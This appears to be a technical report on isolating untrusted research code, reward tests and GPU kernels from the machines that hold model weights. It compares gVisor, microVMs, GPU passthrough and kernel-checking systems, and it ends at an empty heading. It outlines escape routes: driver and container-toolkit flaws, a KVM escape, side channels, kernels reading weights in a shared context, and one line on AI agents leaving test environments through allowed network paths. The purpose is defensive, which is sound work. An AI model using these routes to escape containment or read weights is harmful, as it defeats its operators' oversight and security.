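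*Goldilocks Isolation* reports a more recent test, compiling the Linux kernel with eight parallel jobs. This is a stand-in for a large Python import or a many-process data job, because it opens thousands of small files and starts many short programs. Edera took 5% longer than Docker and was 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata. If "faster" refers to speed, gVisor took about 1.7 times as long as Docker and Kata about 1.6 times. If it refers to time saved, the figures are about 2.6 and 2.2.

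Virtual machines do better at starting processes, which a guest kernel can do without involving the host. In the same paper, Kata and Firecracker both created processes faster than Docker did, and gVisor was the slowest. A preprocessing job that starts a new process for every file would therefore run better in a microVM, provided it reads its data from a virtual disk.

gVisor adds less overhead to reading large files than to opening small ones. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor slowed sequential reads by roughly 20 to 40% and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. A data loader can reduce the overhead of opening files and connections by packing thousands of examples into each file and keeping its connections open. File benchmarks can be misleading, though. In August 2026 a user reported on gVisor's mailing list, in *Unable to reproduce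 gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, that gVisor outperformed runc by a factor of five or six on a disk test. gVisor adds work to every call, so it shouldn't be faster, and the two runs probably weren't doing the same work.

The ranking changes again on a busy machine. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one memory-intensive program for 80 minutes and added a competing program every ten minutes, up to seven. In an ordinary container, the program slowed down as the others arrived, because they all waited for the same locks in the host's kernel. gVisor started slower because it translates memory addresses twice. Firecracker was slow at first, while the guest was getting its memory from the host, but after that the competing programs barely affected it. A lab that runs preprocessing on the CPUs of its training machines should expect some of this contention, which may also slow the weight process.

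The main overhead of the sandbox boundary itself is the time each message takes. Segarra and colleagues sent a 32-byte web request to a server inside each sandbox a million times and timed the replies. The median round trip took 121 microseconds for a plain process, 240 for Firecracker and 387 for gVisor. A training step sent as 5,000 separate calls, each waiting for its reply, would spend 1.9 seconds on round trips under gVisor and 1.2 under Firecracker, which is one more reason to send it as a single call. A lighter protocol than HTTP would reduce these times.

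### Running tests for rewards

When a lab trains a model on programming tasks, the model writes a patch and the training system runs the project's tests to decide the reward. This produces huge numbers of short jobs, each running code that nobody has read. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) describe a system that starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for this purpose. They chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary cloud virtual machines. Kata and Firecracker need either a physical machine or nested virtualization (a virtual machine inside another), which is slower and which some providers don't offer.

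The main danger here is a wrong reward. gVisor's Sentry reimplements Linux, and a correct patch can fail its tests where the Sentry behaves differently from Linux. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 test cases with both runc and gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% with runc and 85.18% with gVisor, a difference of about 1,200 cases. After they fixed bugs in gVisor, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%.

The fixes were mostly small. In one case gVisor wrote the result of a system call to the wrong field, and the terminal program tmux then used 96.6% of a processor core while idle. In another, gVisor lacked a system call for copying part of a file. Some failures had causes outside gVisor. A build of the Thunderbird email app for Android failed often under gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven runs under runc, because one part of the build deleted a directory while another was writing to it. gVisor's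 slower system calls made this collision more likely.

gVisor and runc agree less than their near-equal totals suggest. On the Multi-SWE-bench benchmark, gVisor passed 73.16% of the cases and runc 70.16%, while on Multi-SWE-RL gVisor was 0.92 points behind. A sandbox can't make code more correct, so unreliable tests must cause much of the variation, and errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. A lab should compare the results case by case on its own tasks before it trusts them as rewards.

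Wang and Zheng offer a lighter alternative that uses filters built into Linux to restrict a process and starts in about 6 milliseconds. That suits an agent that runs dozens of 50-millisecond commands a minute on a developer's laptop. But their threat model excludes bugs in the host's kernel, which are the reason to use gVisor or a microVM near weights.

### Routes that remain open

No sandbox helps much against an attack through a service that the sandboxed code may contact. gVisor's developers point out that an attacker doesn't have to break out if a reachable service has an exploitable bug. AI agents can also leave a test environment without breaking the isolation, through a network path that the operators allowed. Even a strict list of permitted addresses can be too loose, because, as Wang and Zheng observe, a program allowed to call one service at an address may reach any other service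 behind the same address.

For research code, the permitted service is the weight process. A microVM around a script forces an attacker to go through that process's message parser, but even a perfect microVM does not make bugs in the parser any harder to exploit. The benefit is that reviewers can concentrate on a few thousand lines of code instead of the whole Linux kernel.

Hardware side channels, such as the Spectre flaws, also remain. gVisor offers little protection against them, and its developers warn that virtual machines can be more exposed to the processor flaw L1TF, which could let a program in one virtual machine read data belonging to another on the same physical core. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes a leak between sandboxes started from the same image. They may share the host's cached copy of the image's files, so a program can learn from timing differences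 what other sandboxes are reading. A lab can avoid both problems by keeping research code and plaintext weights on separate machines, or at least on separate cores with separate images.

### Which sandbox for which job

Data preprocessing parses files from outside the lab, and it spends most of its time on arithmetic and large reads, which gVisor handles well. Reward code needs many short-lived sandboxes. Experiment scripts run for hours, so a boot time of one or two seconds hardly matters, and a real guest kernel is compatible with more of the software a researcher might install. These scripts also communicate continually with the process that holds the weights, which makes them the most useful foothold for an attacker and justifies the stronger separation of a virtual machine. Using a GPU inside any of these sandboxes requires extra measures, because gVisor passes GPU requests on to the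 host's driver and Kata can't assign a physical device to the guest when it runs on Firecracker.

None of the three suits the launcher, because it has to start processes on the host, and a sandbox that allowed this would leave it with most of its power. The lab can instead run the launcher on a machine without weights and let it send only a short list of permitted requests to a small signed program on the weight machine.

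| Job | Sandbox | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data preprocessing | gVisor; a microVM if the job starts many processes | Opening many small files; perhaps 20 to 40% on sequential reads |
| Reward or test execution | gVisor inside a virtual machine, restored from snapshots | Start-up time; compatibility bugs that produce wrong rewards |
| Experiment scripts | Firecracker or Kata, on a machine without weights | One or two seconds to boot; a fraction of a millisecond per call to the weight process, plus network time |
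| Launcher | Separate user and machine, with a small signed program beside the weights | Very little time; the signed program joins the trusted computing base |

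## Giving a sandbox a GPU without exposing the host driver

gVisor and microVMs protect the host by keeping untrusted code away from its operating system kernel. A GPU undoes part of this protection, because its driver normally runs inside that kernel and a program can't use the GPU without sending the driver requests. Research code often needs a GPU even when the real weights are elsewhere. A researcher may want to train a tiny model from scratch to test an idea, or debug a new attention kernel on random numbers before asking anyone to sign it. If the same machine also holds plaintext weights, or will hold them tomorrow, a bug in the driver could expose them.

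### From a CUDA call to the hardware

When a Python script first moves a tensor to the GPU, the CUDA libraries in its process open several device files. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design proposal, lists the main ones: /dev/nvidiactl for the driver as a whole, a numbered file such as /dev/nvidia0 for each GPU, and /dev/nvidia-uvm for memory that the CPU and GPU share. Two modules in the host's kernel handle these files. nvidia.ko handles most operations, and nvidia-uvm.ko moves shared memory between the CPU and GPU as each needs it.

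The libraries send commands with ioctl, the system call for device-specific requests. Each ioctl carries a command number and a pointer to a block of parameters, which may contain further pointers. The driver keeps a tree of objects, such as blocks of memory, and gives the program a numeric handle for each one. A minimal CUDA program used only 14 different ioctls on nvidia.ko, but that count understates how much driver code they lead to. One of them creates objects of many classes, and another carries a second layer of numbered commands inside its parameters.

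To move data, the program asks the driver for a region of device memory, maps it into its own address space, and then reads and writes it directly. To launch a GPU kernel, the CUDA libraries write a command into a mapped queue and then write to a mapped register that signals the GPU. The operating system isn't involved. A sandbox that checks driver calls therefore adds little work once training is under way, but it can't inspect what the GPU kernels do.

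### Flaws in the driver

The driver parses all those parameter blocks with full kernel privileges, and NVIDIA publishes a batch of flaws in it every three or four months. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) dates the two previous bulletins to January 2026 and October 2025. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 flaws in the May bulletin. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. It scored 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. An advisory from the United Arab Emirates' Cyber Security Council, hosted by the Abu Dhabi financial centre ADGM, says the flaw is in the Linux driver and could let an attacker gain privileges and run code.

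According to the Japanese news site Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026 listed 98 flaws in the display driver, 63 of high severity and 35 of medium severity. It also listed 16 in NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines. The total of 114 is about eight times the May total. The driver flaws affect the kernel-level parts of the Windows and Linux drivers and the firmware that runs on the GPU's own control processors. They include reads and writes outside the intended memory, use-after-free errors, integer overflows, missing access checks and mistaken data types.

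That increase may reflect more people looking for bugs with better tools, rather than a worse driver. The bulletin also counts Windows and Linux flaws together, so some don't affect a Linux training machine. Even so, a lab should assume that a capable attacker with direct access to the driver will often have a usable bug.

Patching is also harder than on an ordinary server. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing to researchers, told its administrators to update shared GPU machines and those running untrusted workloads first. It warned that some updates require a reboot or a restart of GPU jobs. A lab in the middle of a long training run has a strong incentive to postpone these updates.

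### Ordinary containers and NVIDIA's toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives an ordinary container access to a GPU by mounting the device files and the driver's user-level libraries into the container before its program starts. NVIDIA requires those libraries to match the host driver's version, so the toolkit takes them from the host instead of the container image. The program's ioctls go straight to the host driver. This adds practically no overhead, but the program can try to exploit any driver bug it can reach through the device files.

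The toolkit is also a target, because it runs with superuser rights on the host while it handles an image that an attacker may have built. The security company Wiz found a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container become superuser on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.0. *CVE-2025-23266*, a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, places it in hooks, which are small programs that run during container setup.

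The attack used a standard Linux environment variable that can make Linux load a particular library into every program that starts. The attacker set this variable in the image and included a malicious library. The toolkit's privileged hook inherited the variable and loaded the library. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that the image's build file needed only three lines and that the flaw put proprietary AI models at risk on machines that several customers share.

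A research cluster that lets anyone submit an image is exposed in the same way as those cloud services. The attacker's code runs during set-up, outside any restrictions the lab places on the container's own program. gVisor can also start GPU containers through this toolkit, so a lab that uses gVisor still has to patch the toolkit and control who may build images.

### gVisor's proxy for the driver

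gVisor includes nvproxy, a stand-in for NVIDIA's driver inside the sandbox. The program opens what looks like /dev/nvidia0, and its ioctls go to the Sentry. For each ioctl, the Sentry takes these steps:

1. It looks up the command number and rejects the call if nvproxy doesn't support it.
2. It copies the parameter block, and every block that it points to, from the program's memory into its own.
3. If the call creates an object or carries a second-level command, it looks up that class or command as well.
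4. It replaces the program's pointers and file descriptors with its own equivalents.
5. It makes the same ioctl on the real device file and copies the results back.

The driver reads the Sentry's copy of the parameters, so another thread in the program can't change them after the Sentry checks them.

Some requests need more work, such as a request to let the GPU use part of a program's ordinary memory. The driver pins that memory, which stops Linux from moving it. The request contains an address in the program's address space, which would not refer to the same memory in the Sentry. The Sentry therefore maps the memory into its own address space, gives the driver the new address, and keeps track of the memory until the program releases it.

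gVisor's *package nvproxy*, the reference documentation for the code, shows four lists for each driver version: ioctls on the main device files, ioctls on the shared-memory file, second-level commands, and object classes. NVIDIA can change the layout of the parameter blocks in any release, so nvproxy accepts only the exact versions it knows. gVisor adds versions as Google's Kubernetes service adopts them and drops them when the service does. A lab that wants the September fixes may therefore have to wait until gVisor supports a driver that contains them.

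nvproxy blocks an attack on the driver if the bug is in a feature that it doesn't support. If the bug is in a supported call, nvproxy passes the attack on to the host driver. gVisor's developers acknowledge this and tell users to update the driver promptly whether or not they use gVisor. In 2023 they couldn't estimate how many of NVIDIA's published flaws stricter checks on parameters would stop, because NVIDIA disclosed too little about them.

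The protection weakens further if an attacker takes over the Sentry. A seccomp filter in the host's kernel still limits the Sentry to approved ioctl numbers. But the filter can't follow pointers into memory, so it can't tell which object class or second-level command a parameter block contains. The attacker could therefore reach the driver with classes and commands that nvproxy would have rejected.

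nvproxy also adds no isolation on the GPU itself. It doesn't check the buffers that the GPU reads and writes directly, and it relies on the driver and the hardware to separate two programs that use the same GPU. By default, the driver stops a program from using objects that another program created. The 2023 proposal mentions that the Sentry could track every object and enforce this rule a second time, if the developers came to think that the driver's own check was inadequate.

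Even some supported calls may get little checking. In April 2026, an outside contributor to gVisor (2026) claimed that nvproxy forwarded certain old or undocumented commands to the host driver without interpreting them. These commands reach the code that communicates with the GPU's firmware processor. The contributor proposed rejecting them, and pointed out that gVisor's proxy for Google's TPUs checks every parameter and refuses unknown commands.

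The set of supported calls has grown with demand. gVisor's developers compiled it by running many GPU programs and recording the calls they made. The 2023 proposal excluded graphics, but operators can now enable graphics and video in nvproxy, which by default allows only computing and basic utilities. In July 2024, distributed training with PyTorch failed on some machines with Nvidia A100 GPUs because nvproxy lacked an ioctl for unmapping memory, which gVisor's developers then added. Each addition exposes a little more of the driver. Removing calls is harder because, according to the proposal, new restrictions can break programs that people already run.

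gVisor's documentation describes the overhead for GPU work as negligible. The argument for this, which Etienne Perot, one of its developers, made in Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, is that most communication with the GPU goes through shared memory, where gVisor adds nothing. He gave no measurements. The argument is sound for launching GPU kernels, and a rough calculation supports it for ioctls. Intercepting a system call adds about 730 nanoseconds at the speeds that gVisor published in 2021, so even 1,000 ioctls in a two-second training step would add about 0.7 milliseconds, or 0.04%, plus the time to copy their parameters.

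The speed of copying data back from the GPU is less certain. A contributor to gVisor's *nvproxy* reported that transfers from the GPU to pageable host memory (ordinary memory that Linux may move) ran slower than they should, which affected many of their users' workloads, and submitted a fix. The slowdown would make little difference to a job that reads back only its loss, but saving a checkpoint or copying out a layer's activations could take longer.

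### Passing the whole GPU to a virtual machine

With device passthrough, the host gives up the GPU and a virtual machine drives it directly. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes this setup in Docker Sandboxes, which runs AI agents and other workloads in virtual machines. The host attaches the GPU to VFIO, a Linux feature for assigning devices to virtual machines, instead of NVIDIA's driver. The virtual machine includes NVIDIA's kernel modules, nvidia.ko and nvidia-uvm.ko, built for its own kernel, along with the libraries and firmware the GPU needs.

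Passthrough depends on the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory a device can read and write. GPUs copy data to and from main memory without going through the CPU. Without an IOMMU, a program that controlled the GPU could make it copy from any address in the host's memory, including the memory of the weight process. The host therefore sets up the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only the memory of its own virtual machine.

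An exploit for the driver use-after-free described in the May bulletin would give the attacker control of the virtual machine's kernel, but that machine contains only the attacker's own job. To reach the host, the attacker would need another bug in the hypervisor, VFIO or the hardware.

TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* describes one such bug in KVM, which Linux's developers fixed in November 2026. On AMD processors, a superuser inside a virtual machine could make KVM keep using a page table it had already freed, then fill that memory with false entries to map the host's memory into the virtual machine. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found the bug, and in a test on a DigitalOcean cloud server, the researchers read about 127 GB of the host's memory. Any plaintext weights in that memory would have been readable too.

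The attack works only on hosts that allow nested virtualization, which a lab can turn off if it runs its sandboxes directly on its own servers. The attack also requires superuser rights inside the virtual machine, but researchers often have these in their own sandboxes, and an attacker could get them through a driver bug.

The GPU's firmware is also exposed, because the virtual machine communicates with it directly. Recent NVIDIA GPUs run only NVIDIA-signed firmware, but signed firmware can still have bugs, and the September bulletin includes firmware flaws. An attacker who altered the GPU's state could try to make the change outlast the sandbox. The host resets the GPU between users, and that reset has to clear the GPU's memory and return its control processors to a known state. If the next user is the weight process, anything the reset misses will be on the same GPU as the weights.

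Linked GPUs add another risk. Training servers commonly connect groups of eight GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, so that each can read the others' memory. This traffic doesn't pass through the IOMMU, so a lab that gives GPUs from one group to different sandboxes must rely on the NVLink switch configuration to keep them apart. Giving the whole group to one sandbox avoids the problem but wastes GPUs when a script needs only one.

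Because Kata Containers can't pass a GPU through on Firecracker, a lab has to choose a monitor such as QEMU and accept more device code on the host. The virtual machine also needs all its memory allocated at the start, because the GPU may write to any part of it at any time. This rules out allocating memory only as programs touch it, which is how microVMs stay small and start quickly. A snapshot would also have to include the GPU's state.

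Passthrough should be fast on a single machine because the program and the driver both run inside the virtual machine, so launching GPU kernels and making most driver calls don't involve the host. It is also proven in practice, since Google's cloud already used it for GPU virtual machines when gVisor's developers wrote their proposal. Networking between machines is harder, and cloud GPU services provide better evidence of its overhead.

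Each sandbox needs a GPU to itself, and somebody has to maintain a second copy of the driver. Docker still calls its GPU support experimental and limits it to Linux hosts with x86 processors. After every upgrade of Docker Sandboxes, the user must rebuild the driver bundle to match the new guest kernel.

A lab can also combine passthrough with gVisor. Perot ran his demonstration this way on a rented Google virtual machine with an Nvidia T4 GPU. nvproxy forwarded the calls to the driver in that virtual machine, not to one on Google's physical host. An attacker who exploited an allowed ioctl would have gained control of only the virtual machine.

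### Splitting one GPU between several users

Many research scripts don't need a whole modern GPU, so labs want to run several on one. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own processing units and memory. The hardware enforces the division, so a program in one instance shouldn't be able to read another's memory or slow it down. But containers that use MIG on one host still share the host driver, so a driver bug could break this isolation. MIG is also hard to combine with gVisor, which doesn't expose the device files that MIG mainly uses.

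NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, a weaker form of sharing, lets several programs use one GPU at the same time. gVisor's developers noted that it protects each program's memory but doesn't isolate errors, so a fault in one program can affect the others. They weren't sure it was safe to offer to sandboxed containers.

NVIDIA's vGPU software shares a GPU between virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own NVIDIA driver and a virtual GPU, and a host program called the Virtual GPU Manager arranges access to the real one. This puts complex NVIDIA code back on the host, where a virtual machine can attack it. The only critical flaw in the September bulletin, CVE-2026-47574, is in the Linux version of this manager. *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026, in Hungarian) reports a CVSS score of 9.9, higher than that of any of the 98 flaws in the display driver.

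The manager also shares bugs with the ordinary driver. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists CVE-2026-24187, the use-after-free that was the worst flaw in the May driver update. vGPU therefore gives up the main benefit of passthrough for research code near plaintext weights. A lab that has to split GPUs should at least avoid putting the weight process and a research script on the same one, since any flaw in how the GPU is divided could then also expose the weights.

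### Forwarding CUDA calls to another process

The sandbox can also do without the device files. A replacement library inside it provides the same functions as CUDA but sends each call as a message to a server process outside. That process has access to the GPU and makes the real call. The design resembles Chrome's GPU process. This approach works in any sandbox that has a network connection or shared memory, including Firecracker.

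An attacker in the sandbox can no longer send malformed ioctls to the driver, because only the server can call it. The attacker can still send malformed messages to the server, and CUDA has hundreds of functions, many of which take pointers. The server also has to load and run GPU kernels that the sandboxed program supplies. A bug in how it handles any of these could give the attacker control of the server and, through it, access to the driver. The lab should therefore run a separate server for each client, each in its own sandbox.

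Speed depends on how often the program waits for a reply. Segarra and colleagues measured 240 microseconds per round trip for Firecracker. At that rate, an inference step with 2,000 calls that each wait for a reply would spend 480 milliseconds on messages and 20 milliseconds on computation. Shared memory would be much faster, and a good replacement library would queue most calls instead of waiting for each reply.

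Large results still take time to move. Suppose an interpretability script reads one layer's activations for 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens, with 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. That is about 67 GB, which takes 6.7 seconds to transfer at 10 GB per second. If the GPU computes the averages the researcher wants and returns only those, the transfer takes almost no time.

| Route | NVIDIA code on the host that the sandbox can attack | Main cost |
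|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Container toolkit and the whole driver behind the device files | Practically none |
| gVisor with nvproxy | The driver code behind supported calls; the toolkit, if gVisor uses it | Only certain driver versions; some slower copies from the GPU |
| Passthrough | None while the virtual machine runs; the GPU's firmware is exposed | A whole GPU for each sandbox, a second driver to maintain, slower start-up |
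| vGPU | Virtual GPU Manager | A share of the GPU instead of all of it |
| MIG in containers | As for an ordinary container | A fixed share of the GPU's memory and processing units |
| Forwarded CUDA calls | The driver, but only through the server | Message latency and large transfers |

### Weights in the sandbox's own GPU memory

All of these routes give the host some protection, but none hides weights from a sandbox that holds them in its GPU memory. A malicious package in such a sandbox can call CUDA's ordinary function for copying device memory to host memory. Every route has to allow this function, because programs use it to read their losses. At most, the set-up for the copy passes through nvproxy, and the IOMMU permits the copy because the destination belongs to the same virtual machine. With MIG, the package and the weights are in the same instance. A forwarding server that accepts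 any CUDA call will carry out the copy.

These routes are therefore most useful for research code with its own GPU and no real weights on it. Passthrough is the strongest choice, preferably on machines that never hold plaintext weights, so that a failed reset or an escape from the virtual machine exposes nothing valuable. The process that holds the weights can also be sandboxed, but this only limits the damage an intruder can do to the host. If a script must use the real weights, they must be in another process's GPU memory, and that process must accept far fewer kinds of request than CUDA does.

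## Whether researcher-written GPU kernels can read the weights

A lab can keep research scripts in microVMs, without access to the GPU's device files, and let them send the weight process only a few kinds of request. But a researcher who writes a faster attention kernel still needs to run it on the GPU that holds the model. If the weight process launches that kernel the way it launches its own, the kernel can read every weight on the GPU. The lab can prevent this for some kernels but not others, depending on what each kernel must compute.

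### Kernels in the same context

*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) compares a CUDA context to a CPU process. A program creates its context with its first CUDA call. The context holds the program's GPU memory, its kernels and a page table that translates the addresses kernels use into physical memory addresses.

All kernels in a context use the same page table. A kernel receives its buffers as pointers and can add any offset to them. The GPU raises an error if the resulting address has no entry in the page table, but it doesn't check whether the address belongs to the buffer the kernel was meant to use. A custom attention kernel with a pointer to some activations can therefore read any tensor in the context and copy it into its output. It can also overwrite the weights.

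The kernel's author doesn't need to know where the weights are. PyTorch requests large blocks of device memory and packs many tensors into each, so the addresses just past an activation buffer often belong to other tensors.

### Separate contexts

Two contexts have separate page tables, so a kernel in one has no address that maps to the other's memory. By default the GPU runs one context at a time, and at each switch it saves the outgoing context's state and discards the cached address translations. This protects data well, but a small kernel can leave most of the GPU idle.

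Several research systems avoid the waste by running everyone's kernels in one shared context, in separate queues called streams, but this removes memory protection. The Multi-Process Service (MPS) keeps that protection by labelling each program's address translations so that no other program can use them. However, when Pavlidakis and colleagues made one program access an illegal address, the MPS server and all the other programs stopped too. A faulty research kernel could therefore end a training run without reading any weights.

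Page tables also don't erase memory. If the weight process releases memory and another program receives the same physical memory before anyone clears it, that program can read what is left. The same applies to registers and to the small, fast memory on the chip. The weight process should therefore overwrite its memory before releasing it. Overwriting all 16 GB on an RTX A4000, a workstation card with a memory bandwidth of 448 GB per second, takes about 36 milliseconds. If the process crashes before it finishes, only a GPU reset can clear the rest.

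### Guardian: a check before every load and store

Guardian lets programs share one context but confines each to its own part of the memory. It works on PTX, NVIDIA's portable intermediate code, which NVIDIA's compiler turns into machine code for a particular GPU. Even closed-source NVIDIA libraries contain PTX. The system has three parts:

1. Before the program runs, a patching tool extracts the PTX of every kernel and adds instructions before each load and store.
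2. A replacement CUDA library forwards every call to a separate manager process.
3. The manager, the only process with access to the GPU, gives each program one continuous partition of memory. It launches the patched kernels and checks the address ranges of all copies.

Each partition's size is a power of two, so two fast bitwise instructions can confine an address to it. Suppose a 16 MB partition starts at the hexadecimal address 7fa2d0000000. If a kernel tries to read 7fa1c0000040, which is outside the partition, the first instruction keeps only the last six digits, 000040. The second adds the start of the partition, so the kernel reads 7fa2d0000040 instead. An illegal access therefore lands in the program's own memory, where it may corrupt that program's data but can't reach other programs' data.

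The two instructions take about 8 cycles, while a load from the GPU's main memory takes 220 to 350. Pavlidakis and colleagues also tried an ordinary comparison with a branch, which reports illegal accesses but takes about 80 cycles and made programs run 1.7 times as long on average.

Guardian's tests ran mostly on the RTX A4000, with some on a GeForce RTX 3080 Ti. The programs were scientific benchmarks and neural networks in Caffe and PyTorch, including ResNet-50 and other image models. On the A4000, Guardian added 4 to 12% to the neural networks' running time, 9% on average. Forwarding the CUDA calls accounted for part of this. On three PyTorch image models, forwarding added 5.5% on average and the checks added a further 7.6%.

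The overhead could be higher for large language models, which none of the tests used. A load from the GPU's fastest cache takes 28 cycles, so a kernel that kept all its data there would lose 28 to 57% to the checks. Kernels for matrix multiplication and attention are often carefully optimized to keep their data in cache.

Guardian isolates programs from each other but doesn't isolate buffers within one program. To protect weights, a lab would have to run the research kernel as a separate program with its own partition, and reviewed code in the manager would have to copy activations into that partition. Partition sizes must be powers of two, so 40 GB of weights would need a 64 GB partition, which would waste some memory.

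Guardian doesn't yet protect constant, texture or unified memory (memory that the CPU and GPU share), or memory that a kernel allocates while it runs. Pavlidakis and colleagues postponed this because machine learning frameworks rarely use these kinds of memory. A hostile author could use them deliberately, so the manager would have to reject any kernel that uses them. The trusted computing base still includes the manager, the patching tool, NVIDIA's compiler and the driver.

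Upkeep is another problem, because Guardian was built for CUDA 11.7 and each new version could break its interception. It intercepts about 400 CUDA functions, since a single library call can start several memory copies and kernels. NVIDIA's libraries also use an undocumented function that returns tables of further functions, and PyTorch and Caffe needed more than 90 of those.

### Honeycomb: a proof before the kernel runs

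*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a validator that analyses a kernel's machine code at load time and accepts the kernel only if it can prove that every memory access stays within the permitted regions. Accesses that pass need no check while the kernel runs. The validator also rejects kernels that read registers before writing to them, which stops a kernel from collecting values that another program left there. It doesn't allow branches to calculated addresses, and Honeycomb puts accepted code in memory that the kernel can't change.

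Honeycomb takes the compiler, the operating system and the GPU driver out of the trusted computing base. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine with a small monitor that it can't modify and that launches only validated kernels. A second monitor runs underneath the GPU driver's virtual machine, checks the driver's commands to the GPU, and prevents the driver from mapping one program's private memory into another's address space. While studying how the driver starts the GPU, Mai and colleagues found five security bugs, which AMD's developers have since fixed.

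Honeycomb's trusted code comes to a little over 82,000 lines, most of them from Rust's standard libraries. The validator itself has about 12,000. Honeycomb removes the need to trust Linux kernel and AMD driver code that Mai and colleagues put at about 1.5 million lines, 18 times the size of Honeycomb's trusted code. AMD's user-level libraries would add another 400,000.

The prototype runs on one consumer graphics card, the AMD RX 6900 XT. Mai and colleagues tested 23 programs: 19 scientific benchmarks, an image classifier, an edge detector, inference with the language model BERT, and fine-tuning of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. BERT took 2% longer than on an unmodified system and GPT-2 took no longer, because both spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which needed no added checks. The edge detector slowed the most, taking 27% longer, mainly because Honeycomb's replacement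 driver handles large copies poorly.

Validation happens once, when the program loads, and took 162 milliseconds for all of GPT-2's kernels. A researcher could therefore have each new version of a kernel checked almost at once, without a reviewer. Each launch takes longer, though (25 microseconds instead of 13 for an empty kernel), which matters for programs that launch many tiny kernels. Copying data between the CPU and GPU also slowed, from 10.6 GB per second to 2.2, because a single CPU core did the encryption.

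Like Guardian, Honeycomb was built to separate programs from one another, but it also divides each program's address space into regions with different permissions. The program's own kernels cannot access one of these regions. A lab could put the weights in that region and let only its signed kernels use them.

The prototype isn't ready to keep researcher-written kernels from reading the weights. Mai and colleagues hadn't yet turned on memory encryption for the virtual machine that runs the GPU driver, because passing the GPU through to it caused complications. They also found it harder to make PyTorch load the validated kernels than to validate them. A version for NVIDIA GPUs would have to decode machine code that NVIDIA documents only briefly.

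### A kernel that passes and one that doesn't

Consider a kernel that receives a pointer to an activation buffer, act, and a pointer to scratch space, scratch. It doubles each activation and writes the result to the scratch space. The GPU runs it as 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread handles one number:

i = 256 × block + thread

scratch[i] = 2 × act[i]

Each buffer holds 32,768 four-byte numbers, or 131,072 bytes. The kernel's author also supplies preconditions, which are limits on the values the kernel may receive. Here, the preconditions are that each block has 256 threads, there are at most 128 blocks, and both pointers point to the start of their buffers.

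The validator works backwards from the load instruction to find how the kernel calculated the address. It arrives at

address = act + 4 × (256 × block + thread), with block from 0 to 127 and thread from 0 to 255.

The lowest possible address is act, and the highest is act + 131,068. A four-byte read from the highest address ends exactly at the end of the buffer, so every possible load is safe. The same reasoning applies to the store. Before each launch, the monitor compares the actual arguments with the preconditions. It rejects a launch with 129 blocks, or one where act points to the weights. For a matrix multiplication kernel, 41 such comparisons took only 0.04 microseconds.

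Honeycomb requires only that addresses stay within a region. Tighter preconditions, like the ones here, would let the same method confine a kernel to individual buffers.

Now change the kernel so that it reorders the activations according to a list in memory:

scratch[i] = act[idx[i]]

The address now depends on a value that the kernel reads from memory. The validator doesn't track such values, so it treats idx[i] as if it could be any 32-bit number. At four bytes per element, the load could reach 16 GiB past the start of the buffer, a distance equal to the test card's entire memory. The validator therefore rejects the kernel, even if every index in the real list is within bounds. The author can get it accepted by checking that idx[i] is less than 32,768 before the load.

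Such a check can slow the program if it is in the wrong place. In one scientific benchmark, a single check inside an inner loop slowed the program by 19%, and moving it to the outer loop removed the slowdown. The GPT-2 program needed 44 checks, all in sorting kernels that took less than 0.02% of its running time. The validator also rejects some safe code because it doesn't recognise the compiler's shortcuts. In one case, the compiler turned a subtraction into a single instruction that inverts bits, and Mai and colleagues had to rewrite the source to avoid it.

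Guardian would run the reordering kernel without changes to its source. A bad index would return a wrong number from the kernel's own partition. But if the weights were in the same partition, Guardian would let the kernel read them.

### Bounds checks in hardware

GPU makers could build these checks into the chip. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design from researchers at NVIDIA. The system records the start and size of every memory allocation and gives each one a random tag, which it stores in unused bits of the pointer. The compiler adds an instruction before each access to compare the address and tag with the record. A small cache keeps the eight most recently used records, which is enough because the kernels the researchers studied used fewer than eight allocations at a time, even when more than a thousand existed.

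Ibn Ziad and colleagues simulated the design on a model of NVIDIA's GA100 chip and found an average slowdown of 2.3% across 28 kernels, mostly from scientific programs. cuCatch, an earlier NVIDIA tool that does similar checks in software, slowed the same kind of work by 29%. No GPU has the new hardware yet.

GPUArmor is meant to catch mistakes and would do little against a hostile author. For compatibility with older code, the hardware skips the check for any pointer whose tag is zero, so a malicious kernel could set the tag to zero and read any memory. A lab could close this gap by having the hardware reject untagged pointers, but this would break older libraries.

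GPUArmor also can't distinguish between tensors within a single allocation. Since PyTorch packs many tensors into each block, GPUArmor would treat an activation buffer and a weight matrix in the same block as one object. Ibn Ziad and colleagues suggest connecting the checks to the software that divides up the blocks. Without that, the hardware bounds checks would not stop a kernel from reading past the activation buffer into the weights.

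### Attacks through a trusted kernel

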